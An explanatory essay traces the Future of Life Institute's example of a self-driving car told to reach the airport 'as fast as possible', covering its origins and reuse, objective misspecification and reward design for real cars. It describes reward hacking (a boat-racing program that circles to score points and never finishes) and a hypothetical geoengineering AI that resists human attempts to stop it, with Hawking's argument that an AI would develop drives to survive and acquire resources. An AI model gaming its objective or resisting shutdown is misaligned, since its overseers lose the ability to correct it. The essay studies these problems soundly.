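# The Future of Life Institute's example of the car that takes "as fast as possible" literally

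## What does the Future of Life Institute's page say about the car?

In this thought experiment, a passenger asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and the car does so, sacrificing everything the passenger did not think to mention. People who write about AI safety use the example to introduce the worry that a machine can do exactly what its user asked and still do something the user never wanted.

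One version of the example is on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the institute and is its president. Tegmark dates its official launch to 24 May 2014, when a panel at MIT discussed subjects from synthetic biology to autonomous weapons (*FLI launch event @ MIT*, 2014). By August 2015, Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

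The car appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers. The page comes first among the most popular posts in the institute's *Our content* list.

"Alignment" here means making an AI system's goals match what people want of it. A system can have a "goal" in this sense without having a mind. The institute's example is a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain by saying it has the goal of hitting a target, whether or not it feels anything.

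The institute distinguishes narrow AI, which does one job, such as driving a car, from general AI, which would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. Designing AI is itself a cognitive task, as I. J. Good pointed out in 1965, so a general AI might improve itself repeatedly until it became a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task.

### The two scenarios

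The car example appears under the heading "How can AI be dangerous?". The institute first writes that most researchers think a superintelligent AI is unlikely to show emotions like love or hate, and that they see no reason to expect it to become intentionally kind or cruel. It then describes the two scenarios that it says experts consider most likely.

One scenario is an AI "programmed to do something devastating", such as an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In the wrong hands, these weapons could easily cause mass casualties. An arms race could also lead to an unintended AI war that causes mass casualties. Builders would make the weapons extremely difficult to switch off so that an enemy couldn't disable them, and people could plausibly lose control of them as a result. The institute says this danger exists even with narrow AI and grows as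 systems become more intelligent and autonomous.

The other scenario is an AI that is given a beneficial task but "develops a destructive method for achieving its goal". The institute writes that this can happen whenever people fail to fully align the AI's goals with their own, which it calls "strikingly difficult". It then gives two one-sentence examples.

The car is the first example. The institute says that if you ask an "obedient intelligent car" to get you to the airport as fast as possible, you might arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit", because the car did "not what you wanted but literally what you asked for". The institute does not explain these details, but the helicopters are presumably the police and the vomit is presumably from the cornering. Readers also have to infer that the request specified speed but left out comfort and the law.

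The page's next example is a superintelligent system given an ambitious geoengineering project (a deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate). The system might do great ecological damage as a side effect and treat any human attempt to stop it as "a threat to be met".

The two examples differ in more than scale. The passenger in the car has a horrible ride but still gets to the airport, and nothing in the sentence implies that the car would refuse an order to slow down. The geoengineering system does far more damage and also resists correction. The institute doesn't argue for why it would resist, but the physicist Stephen Hawking, who sat on its scientific advisory board, did so in a Reddit question-and-answer session, which Tegmark (2015) posted on the institute's site as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Hawking wrote that an extremely intelligent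 AI would probably develop a drive to survive and to acquire resources, whatever its goal, because both make success more likely. On that argument, a system set on changing the climate has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, whereas a car can follow an order too literally without any such drive.

Both scenarios contain a machine that people cannot stop. Engineers make the weapon hard to switch off so that the enemy can't do it. The geoengineering system resists being stopped because of its goal, even though nobody designed it to resist.

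### Competence, malevolence and ants

The institute concludes from these cases that the concern about advanced AI "isn't malevolence but competence". A superintelligent AI will be extremely good at achieving its goals, which is a problem if those goals are not aligned with people's. The institute compares this to a green hydroelectric project. The person in charge probably bears ants no ill will, but if the water has to cover an anthill, "too bad for the ants". The institute writes that a key aim of AI safety research is never to put humanity in the ants' position.

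The ant comparison illustrates a different problem from the car example. The ants are harmed through indifference, because they happen to live in the way of a dam that serves somebody else. The car makes its own passenger sick by obeying an incomplete request. The institute covers both problems with the phrase "if those goals aren't aligned with ours". The conclusion also fits the weapons example poorly. A person who releases killer drones on a city is malevolent, so the conclusion holds there only if "malevolence" means malevolence in the machine.

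On the page, the Future of Life Institute favours speeding up safety research over slowing AI down. It has since abandoned that position, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

### Date and authorship

The institute's content list dates the page to 14 November 2015, but the text on the site in August 2026 is a later version. Its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California and Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, published the same year. Below the two scenarios is now a box on "Slaughterbots", another name for lethal autonomous weapons, with the text that the technology "is already here". The box separates the scenarios from the sentence that begins "As these examples illustrate", so readers go directly from autonomous weapons to the claim that malevolence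 is not the concern.

A long section on misconceptions further down the page began as a separate essay, the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which the content list dates to 7 August 2016. That essay includes a shorter version of the anthill story, so the story now appears twice on the page.

The earliest dated copy found so far is a blog's repost, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from February of that year. It has both scenarios in their present wording, including the car, but has no box. An undated repost by the news agency Pressenza may preserve an older version. It gives an earlier web address for the page, has no myths section, and goes straight from the geoengineering project to the anthill.

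Even the November 2015 date is uncertain, because the institute's site does not always show when a text first appeared. The site dates the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), to 28 October 2015, but one of Hawking's questioners on Reddit had already quoted from it before then and said Hawking signed it "earlier this year". The page therefore probably dates from November 2015, or possibly a little earlier. The car sentence was certainly on it by February 2018 and may well have been there from the start, though no dated copy confirms or rules this out.

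The institute names no author for the passage, but several things suggest that Tegmark wrote it. The page opens with a quotation from him. In October 2015 he told the anthill story to the columnist David Pogue, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, with the same green hydroelectric plant and the same assurance that the person in charge is not evil. He also mentioned King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got precisely that. The trouble with really smart machines that obey us, Tegmark said, is that "they will do exactly what we tell them to do; literally". The airport example makes the same point. The page ends by describing a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and Tegmark used almost the same words in his remarks for a Future of Life Institute look back at 2016.

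On 8 October 2015 the news agency UPI (2015) reported Hawking's reply to a teacher who had argued that the real danger in AI was unpredictable behaviour in code that ruthlessly optimizes a function people wrote themselves. The reply contains the page's lines on competence and the anthill in nearly the same words, except that Hawking wrote "we're in trouble" and the page has "we have a problem". UPI also reported that he selected about 15 words a minute from a screen and took weeks over his answers, so his version may be older than the date suggests. Tegmark posted Hawking's reply on the institute's site four days after the UPI report.

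It is unclear who borrowed from whom. Neither Hawking's answers nor Pogue's excerpts contain the car example, though Tegmark tells it under his own name in *Life 3.0*. Tegmark most likely wrote the passage or supplied most of its material, but a colleague could have assembled it from sentences already in circulation.

### Are there only two dangers?

In 2015, others were dividing the dangers of AI into two kinds, much as the institute does. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, wrote of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" in what appears to be the same survey that GiveWell published that August. The institute's division is less tidy because its weapons scenario includes deliberate killing, accidental killing in a war started by mistake, and loss of control. The last two are unintended, so they could as well be grouped with the geoengineering project. *How can AI be dangerous*, which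 reuses the passage and comes from MITA, a Maltese government body, omits the sentence about accidental war. That makes the weapons scenario look more like plain misuse, although the part about losing control remains.

Some harms fit neither scenario well. When someone uses an ordinary chatbot to write fraudulent emails, nobody has programmed it to do something devastating, and it isn't using a destructive method for a good purpose. It does what its user asked and wanted, and other people are harmed. Open Philanthropy's "misuse" covers this case, since it includes what people do with a system as well as what they build it for. Harms from competition are harder to place in either scenario. A company that releases an unreliable product to beat a rival has not deliberately built anything devastating, and the product may do damage simply by breaking down.

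The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a finer classification, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), in the same month that the institute gives for its page. It sorts systems by how and when they became dangerous. The causes are deliberate action, mistakes, the environment (such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory) and changes the system makes to itself. Each can operate before or after deployment, which gives eight categories. The airport example belongs under mistakes after deployment, where Yampolskiy lists the user who issues "a poorly thought-through command". The car recognizes the words correctly, so its case differs from the misheard commands he lists separately, such as "wreck a nice beach" for "recognize speech". The institute's beneficial-goal scenario also includes the geoengineering project, but Yampolskiy's distinction by timing would separate it from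 the car. The project would probably go under mistakes of design, where he discusses systems that protect themselves from modification or shutdown because nobody built them to cooperate.

Yampolskiy also disagrees about what matters most. He observes that most safety work deals with systems that are dangerous because of poor design, but he considers deliberate malevolent design the most important problem, because someone who builds a harmful AI on purpose can include every other kind of unsafe component in it. He adds that sceptics can dismiss accidents as quirks of a particular implementation, but cannot say that of a system whose maker wants it to do harm. The institute, which helped to fund his paper, concluded nearly the opposite about malevolence, though the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yampolskiy asks which AI would be the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against,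 and does not estimate how likely anyone is to build one. The institute was choosing the scenarios that experts thought most likely, and its remark about malevolence concerns the motives of machines, not those of their makers.

By 2026, lists of AI risks had grown much longer. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 categories of risk that earlier researchers had distilled from 74 frameworks. One category was competition. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with "dangerous capabilities" for the highest, and an average 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. The institute's passage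 mentions competition only as an arms race in weapons, and it doesn't mention the concentration of power, which the experts also rated among the five most severe risks.

Even with twenty-four categories, there is still overlap. Saeri and colleagues put people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks", and harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident under "dangerous capabilities". They acknowledge in a footnote that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

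## Where did the airport example come from, and who has reused it?

The airport example was in circulation almost ten months before the date on the institute's page. On 26 January 2015, the Computing Community Consortium, which encourages long-range research in computing, published a guest post on its blog by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, titled *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Horvitz, also a computer scientist and a former AAAI president, ran Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) were responding to "several luminaries" who had spoken publicly about AI as a threat to humanity.

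The blog has the opening of the essay and a link to the rest. The passage about the car also appears in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, under the heading "(misleading title removed)". After covering programming errors and cyberattacks, Dietterich and Horvitz turned to risks that resemble the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. They imagined someone telling a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and asked whether it would floor the accelerator and "drive at 300 mph while running over pedestrians".

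They added that the press had recently carried troubling scenarios of this kind, but they didn't name any. No earlier airport story is known, and they may have meant only stories about machines that take orders literally.

### What Dietterich and Horvitz used it for

The Future of Life Institute states that the car might take the instruction literally. Dietterich and Horvitz asked whether it would, and they clearly expected that a well-designed car would not. They grouped the car with fears of out-of-control superintelligence, wrote that in every such case people had failed to instruct the AI correctly, and added that this "is not a new problem."

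They proposed building systems that work out what people intend instead of carrying out commands literally. A system should also check whether most people would consider the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable". It should monitor itself for signs of bugs, cyberattacks or a failure to understand what it is doing, and know when to stop and "ask for directions".

Working out what the passenger intends is a different test from checking what most people would accept, though Dietterich and Horvitz treated them as one. The two usually give the same answer, because a passenger who says "as quickly as possible" doesn't want to run anyone over. But a passenger who is about to miss a flight might really want the car to do 125 mph. If the car considered only his intent, it would speed up. Also checking what most people find reasonable would prevent that.

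### The argument on LessWrong

The LessWrong user who posted the passage thought Dietterich and Horvitz were playing down the risk of human extinction. After the car example, they had written that AI doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". The poster objected that their proposed solutions were far beyond the technology of 2015, since nobody could build a machine with a common-sense grasp of what is reasonable, or one that reliably noticed when it was going wrong. The poster also objected that Dietterich and Horvitz hadn't engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a different kind of problem. The poster suspected that they didn't believe superintelligence would ever arrive and imagined an endless series of slightly better Siris.

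One person replied that the excerpt was misleading because it stopped mid-paragraph. Dietterich and Horvitz had gone on to write that much work remained, and had urged researchers, companies and funders to do more. The same person asked for a correction and a new title. The poster answered that quoting someone's actual words could hardly be inaccurate, but offered to change the title and add the missing text, which explains the present heading.

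Another participant pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third signatories listed on the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research. The participant read them as telling the public not to panic about the Terminator because researchers took safety seriously and had it under control. The poster replied that researchers did not have it under control, and that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence.

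The participant then said that "under control" meant only that people were working on it. As evidence, the participant challenged the poster to find a phrase in the essay that matched an open problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI's Nate Soares had presented the problem a few days later at an AAAI workshop that Dietterich attended. The participant didn't name the problem, but it was probably corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Dietterich and Horvitz had written that AI systems should "always be open for feedback".

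The replies answered the charge that Dietterich and Horvitz were dismissive well. The complete passage asks for more safety work, and both had signed a letter asking for the same thing. The replies did less to answer the poster's objection about superintelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz had treated a runaway superintelligence as a larger version of the car, with the same cause and presumably the same solution. Whether that is right depends on whether people could still correct the system after it had misunderstood them. One commenter came close to this point by arguing that superintelligence is a serious risk only if it is extreme, has goals unlike ours and arrives quickly, and that the quick arrival is the most doubtful of these conditions. The poster agreed that a slow arrival would be less risky, but noted that Dietterich and Horvitz hadn't made that argument.

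### The second version, October 2015

In March 2015 Dietterich repeated the remark about science fiction, but applied it more narrowly, to machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people (Stauth, 2015, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, Oregon State University). The Future of Life Institute also dismisses that story. Dietterich welcomed Elon Musk's gift to the institute, and said the biggest risk was that complex algorithms "may not always work". The airport example is about a different risk, because the car's algorithms work very well, and it finds and takes the fastest route to the airport.

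That October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published a revised version of their essay, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. They cut the car's speed from 300 mph to 125, and the car now puts "pedestrians and other drivers at risk" instead of running over pedestrians. This is easier to picture, since no production car of the time could reach 300 mph and many ordinary ones can reach 125.

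Dietterich and Horvitz replaced the sentence about science fiction with a reason for doubt. They argued that a chain reaction in which AI designs ever better AI runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits that computational complexity sets on learning and reasoning. They allowed that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability, and they asked computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, however slight and distant the danger might seem. Linn's announcement of the article for Microsoft Research, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, quoted that request near the top, so the publicity now stressed the concern that the LessWrong poster had found missing.

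They still wrote that the problem was not new, offered the same remedy, and described many of the superintelligence scenarios as "variations on this theme", so it would be an overstatement to say that they had changed their minds. They considered near-term risks more important and now listed five of them, adding the difficulty of passing control between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. No evidence shows that the argument on LessWrong prompted the revision.

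### Did the institute borrow it?

The institute's page is dated a few weeks after the revised essay. It has the same title as the January version, apart from an ampersand, and its passenger gives nearly the same order. The people involved also knew of each other's work. Dietterich and Horvitz had signed the institute's letter, and the institute's page lists a video of Horvitz, Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discussing the future of AI.

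None of this proves that the institute borrowed the example. It was already using the phrase "benefits and risks" in May 2014, when its launch panel was called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". A trip to the airport is also an obvious choice for a story about a passenger in a hurry. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote "quickly" where the institute has "fast", and their car endangers people outside it, while the institute's car makes its own passenger sick and is chased by helicopters. If the press did carry such a story before January 2015, Dietterich, Horvitz and the institute could all have taken it from there. Tegmark may well have read the essay or heard the example from Horvitz, but no document shows that he did.

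### Tegmark's retelling

Tegmark (2017) retells the story in chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*, published by Knopf, while discussing how an AI could learn people's goals. The wording is close to the institute's, and the helicopters and vomit remain, but here the passenger complains on arrival. He exclaims, "That's not what I wanted!" and the car can "justifiably" answer, "That's what you asked for." This exchange, which is not on the institute's page, gives the car a fair defence and makes the passenger partly responsible.

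Tegmark follows the car example with the story of King Midas, who finds that he can't eat gold and then accidentally turns his daughter into gold. He also writes that in stories about a genie who grants three wishes, the first two wishes vary, but the third is almost always to undo them. He concludes that a machine can't learn what people want from their words alone. It also needs a detailed model of the world, including the preferences that seem too obvious to state, "such as that we don't like vomiting or eating gold".

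Tegmark, like Dietterich and Horvitz, wants machines that understand what a request is for. But Dietterich and Horvitz offered this as the answer to the problem, while Tegmark considers it only a first step, because a machine may learn people's goals without adopting them.

The book also gives a clue to who wrote the institute's passage. Shortly before the car example, Tegmark repeats the lines about competence and the anthill. He uses "we're in trouble", as in Stephen Hawking's answer on Reddit, whereas the institute's page has "we have a problem". Tegmark evidently had access to both versions, or had written both.

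### Reprints and retellings

The institute's wording has spread mostly through copying. The technology news site Futurism has the car passage unchanged in an undated reprint titled *What is AI?*, and so does Pressenza. The institute also links to versions of its page in Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

The Maltese government body MITA kept almost all of the institute's sentence but changed the ending. Its passenger arrives "chased by ten police cars" and with a court case for reckless driving pending. Oddly, the passenger seems to be the one charged, although the car was driving. The new ending makes explicit the legal trouble that the helicopters in the original only imply. It also leaves out the vomit, which was the only sign that the passenger cared about comfort as well as the law.

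Popular articles have loosened the wording further. IT Chronicles' undated *Dangers & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls the car the "classic illustration" of an AI that finds a destructive way to do something useful. The car breaks every traffic law, causes accidents and ends up "freaking you out completely". The order is to drive "as quickly as possible", as in Dietterich and Horvitz, but all the surrounding material comes from the institute, including the two scenarios and the geoengineering project. The word "quickly" is therefore poor evidence of where a writer found the story.

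The same mixture appears in *Is Artificial Intelligence Dangerous?* (2021) by Bernard Marr, a business and technology writer with a regular column in Forbes. Marr uses the car to illustrate one of several risks, a mismatch between our goals and the machine's. Told to get to the airport "as quickly as possible", the car does "literally what you asked" and leaves "a trail of accidents". The phrase "literally what you asked" is close to the institute's wording, and the injured third parties resemble those in Dietterich and Horvitz.

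Marr's lesson differs from both. He blames the fact that nobody specified that the car must respect the rules of the road because we value human life. This suggests that a more careful order would fix the problem, but a car that obeyed every traffic law could still brake and corner hard enough to make its passenger sick. The passenger would then need to add an instruction about comfort, and probably others after that.

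In the book chapter *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018), Douglas Summers Stay quotes the 125 mph version and agrees with Dietterich and Horvitz that a machine has to understand intent. He argues against relying on longer instructions, because no command in ordinary language can include all the limits the speaker has in mind. His own example is a boy who hits a baseball through a window and whose mother tells him not to "do that again". She might mean that he should never hit a ball, play near the house, or move his arms. The boy understands that she also wouldn't want him to throw a stick near a lamp indoors, although she mentioned neither.

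Summers Stay concludes from the car example that making AI safe is a version of the old problem of making it understand language and common sense. He finds this encouraging, because research that makes AI more useful should then also make it safer. This assumes that a machine that understands a wish will act on it.

No textbook or language exercise that uses the car has turned up so far. The slides for Weld's *Beneficial AI*, a lecture for an artificial intelligence course at the University of Washington in autumn 2016, have a section called "Sorcerer's Apprentice", the name that Dietterich and Horvitz gave to this group of risks, but the example is a cleaning robot rather than the car. Told to clean up as much dirt as possible, the robot makes messes so that it can clean them. Told not to make any itself, it turns off the lights and puts obstacles on the floor so that a person might make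 one. Told to keep the room as clean as possible, it locks out the cat and ideally would lock out the humans too.

The robot suits a lecture better than the car does because students can watch each fix fail. Weld ends the sequence by telling the robot never to commit harm, then points out that harm is hard to define and differs from person to person. He tells his students that Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, and the intelligence explosion are "a dangerous distraction from real issues". His position is nearer to Dietterich and Horvitz's than to the institute's, because he takes literal obedience seriously as an engineering problem but doesn't accept that it leads to superintelligence.

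### Older stories of literal obedience

Many writers make the same point without a car. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a machine that is supposed to clear plastic bottles from a beach. The machine buys bottled water, pours the water on the sand and puts the empties in the bin. The paper also quotes Russell, who compares the problem to the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, and says "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". His wording is nearly the same as the institute's phrase about the car.

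Summers Stay adds stories about golems, wish-granting fish and bargains with the devil, and finds that in all of them someone's request is technically satisfied in a way that goes against what the person really wanted. The stories do share this pattern, but the requests go wrong for different reasons.

Dietterich and Horvitz named their category after the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom fetches water as he intended but never stops. The story doesn't fit their car very well, since the car's task ends at the airport. It fits the institute's geoengineering project better, because there too people try to stop something they started and fail.

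*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article arguing that states have a duty to regulate AI in case it threatens human survival, explains AI alignment using Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in Peggy Parish's children's books who has trouble with the meaning of words. When told to dust the furniture, she spreads fine dirt over it, and when told to put the lights out, she unscrews the bulbs and leaves them on the doorstep. Druzin and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous instructions, and a clearer word would have helped her. It wouldn't help the car, which gets the meaning of "as fast as possible" right but isn't told the passenger's other wishes.

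Midas also leaves something out, since he forgets to exempt his food and his family. But his wish was foolish to begin with, and a listener can conclude that he was greedy and got what he deserved, whereas wanting to catch a flight isn't greedy. The closest match among the old stories is probably Tithonus, whom Zeus made immortal without giving him eternal youth. Living forever is a reasonable wish, and anyone who made it would obviously want to stay young as well.

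The car example makes the same point with less at stake and without any magic. Readers know what cars do and have probably been in a hurry, so they can easily supply the passenger's unstated wishes not to be made ill, break the law or hurt anyone. In the institute's version, the passenger also survives and can ask for a gentler ride next time. The genie's third wish offers a similar chance to correct a mistake, but Tithonus never gets one. In the January 2015 version, a corrected request would come too late to protect the pedestrians.

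## Why does a literal request for speed produce a bad journey?

A car that minimizes only journey time ignores the passenger's unstated wishes, so it will subject the passenger to any amount of danger or nausea to arrive a second sooner. Its objective is misspecified, which means that the quantity it minimizes leaves out or misstates something people care about.

Russell (2014) described the general problem two months before Dietterich and Horvitz published their car example. He did so in *Of myths and moonshine*, a reply on Edge.org to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Russell wrote that a system optimizing over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. His line about getting exactly what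 you ask for comes from the same passage.

The word "often" matters because a variable goes to an extreme only if changing it helps with the objective. Taking bends faster gets the passenger to the airport sooner, while changing the radio station has no effect on arrival time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a precise version of this for cases where the things people care about compete for limited resources. If the optimization settles on a final state, everything the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If anything left out were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it further to gain more of what the objective counts.

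### An invented trip of 40 km

Suppose the airport is 40 km away and the car can average 60, 100, 160 or 200 km/h. The trip takes 40, 24, 15 or 12 minutes, so a car that minimizes only travel time chooses 200 km/h. These figures and the penalties below are invented.

Suppose the car adds to the travel time a penalty for danger and sickness, measured as the extra minutes of travel the passenger would accept to avoid them. It then chooses the speed with the lowest total.

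| Average speed (km/h) | Time (min) | Penalty (min) | Total | Total with penalties × 10 | Total with penalties ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | **40** | 40 |
| 100 | 24 | 2 | **26** | 44 | 24.2 |
| 160 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 215 | **17** |
| 200 | 12 | 60 | 72 | 612 | 18 |

With the right penalties, the best speed is 100 km/h. Much higher speeds aren't worth it because each extra km/h saves less time than the one before, while braking distance and the sideways force in a bend both grow with the square of the speed. Going from 60 to 61 km/h saves about 39 seconds on this trip, but going from 199 to 200 saves less than four. A car that minimizes only travel time would still speed up to save those few seconds.

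The car has to weight the omitted wishes properly as well as include them. If the penalties for danger and sickness are ten times too large, the car drives at 60 km/h and the passenger may miss the flight. If they are ten times too small, it drives at 160 km/h, even though it takes both into account. The penalties don't have to be exact, since 100 km/h remains the best choice as long as they are between half and eight times their correct size.

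An engineer could instead leave out the penalties and ban speeds above 160 km/h. This would prevent the worst result, but the car would still go too fast. It would drive at exactly 160, because going slower would take longer and nothing in the objective favours it. A limit of 100 km/h would produce the right speed here, but only because whoever chose the limit already knew the right speed, and the car would still drive at 100 in fog.

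### A boat that never finished its race

A trained system had shown the same kind of failure by December 2016. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they reflected the aim of finishing.

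The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never had to finish the course, and on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

The car does reach the airport. Its passenger asked for speed, which he wanted, but left out the other things he wanted. OpenAI instead rewarded its boat-racing program for points, as a substitute for finishing the race. Points were a reasonable substitute for a player who raced in the normal way, and a less capable program might never have found the lagoon where it could keep scoring without finishing.

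Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the program exploits a training reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that both terms unfairly blame a program for correctly optimizing a flawed objective. Tegmark's car defends itself the same way when its passenger complains.

### Writing an objective for a real car

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the reward function's scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher.

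They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. All of them came from research papers, so the results don't show how commercial cars behave.

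Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. A car that is still learning crashes a lot, and if the penalty for each crash is too large, the car may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues give an example very close to the institute's car, in which the reward function leaves out something people want. If it counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passenger's experience, the car may learn to drive with high acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). To add the passenger's experience, someone has to define it. Knox and colleagues point out that a passenger can be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the car was never in danger. Breaking the law is also hard to score, because the penalties include fines, time in court and perhaps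 prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. They suggest expressing everything in money, as the US Department of Transportation did when it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan describes similar difficulties from six years of working one day a week at the self-driving car company Waymo. Dragan, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, worried about how to define passenger comfort and how to make a car drive "in a way that doesn't freak people out".

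Most designers combine whatever reward terms they can define into a weighted sum, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Researchers on eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their reward functions, and all had adjusted the weights or the list of terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This may explain why Knox and colleagues found no driving equivalent of the circling boat. A designer who saw one would have changed the reward before publishing, but other faults could remain in situations that nobody tested.

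*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such a fault. An obstacle blocks the road, and the car loses points for every moment it waits. A human driver would wait as long as necessary, but the car's waiting penalties can eventually exceed the penalty for a collision, and then it scores better by hitting the obstacle. A bigger collision penalty would only make the car wait longer before hitting the obstacle.

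Abouelazm and colleagues added a penalty for risk, which grows as the car gets dangerously close to something. They tested it in a simulator, at junctions without traffic lights. With traffic at half its maximum density, cars that had learned from rewards for progress and obeying traffic rules collided in 42.5 percent of runs. Adding terms for driving style and comfort reduced this to 35.5 percent, and adding the risk penalty reduced it to 19.6 percent. But the risk penalty also made cars leave the road more often, in 7.3 percent of runs instead of 0.2 percent. When traffic was heavy, the increase was similar, and the researchers describe it as a necessary trade-off.

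Other results suggest that exact weights can matter less than having the right terms. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that changing the weights in a driving planner had only a minor effect in tests, while removing a term clearly hurt performance. This fits the invented trip, where 100 km/h scores best across a wide range of penalties. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a car that learned from safety rewards alone scored 72.0 on a standard driving measure. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Some improvement was to be expected because the measure includes progress and comfort. However, the 2025 survey warns that too many terms can conflict with one another and obscure the main task.

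Too much caution causes its own problems. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that anyone would say they want an autonomous car to avoid collisions, but that people have many other preferences too. In San Francisco, she had often got stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. According to the article, extremely safe cars also go too slowly and brake so often that they make their passengers sick. A passenger could therefore get sick whether the penalty for danger is too small or too large.

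### Travel time against motion sickness

Certosini, Capitani and Annicchiarico (2020) estimated how much reducing motion sickness lengthens a drive in *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction*. They simulated a car on 120 km of Italian motorway, most of it winding through mountains. They kept its acceleration below 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) and used a model of motion sickness to predict what share of people would vomit.

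| What the car minimizes | Travel time | Highest predicted share vomiting |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 58 min 26 s | 31.7% |
| Time and jerk, three weights | about 67 to 68 min | 38.6% to 43.7% |
| Time and acceleration | 71 min | 21.3% |
| Time and predicted sickness | 69 min 3 s | 20.6% |
| Time and predicted sickness, heavier weight | 76 min 20 s | 14.8% |

The vomit in the institute's example is therefore not much of an exaggeration. Even with a cap on acceleration, the fastest trip would make nearly a third of people sick. Adding less than 11 minutes to the trip reduces the predicted share by about a third, and adding 18 minutes reduces it by more than half. The most efficient method increases the penalty as predicted sickness builds up, so the car can drive fast while its passengers feel well and slow down on winding stretches when they feel sick.

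Engineers often use jerk to measure comfort, so penalizing it seemed sensible. But when the car's only penalty was on jerk along its direction of travel, the trip was slower and the passengers got sicker. Like the CoastRunners points, jerk was a plausible substitute for the real goal that failed once a system optimized for it. An earlier study by the same group found that penalizing acceleration helped but lowering the cap on it didn't. The invented trip suggests a likely reason, since a car with only a cap still gains time by accelerating right up to it.

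These are predictions for an average population, and no real passengers took part. The review *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes another planning method that reduced a standard measure of motion sickness by 21 percent in simulation and 37 percent in experiment.

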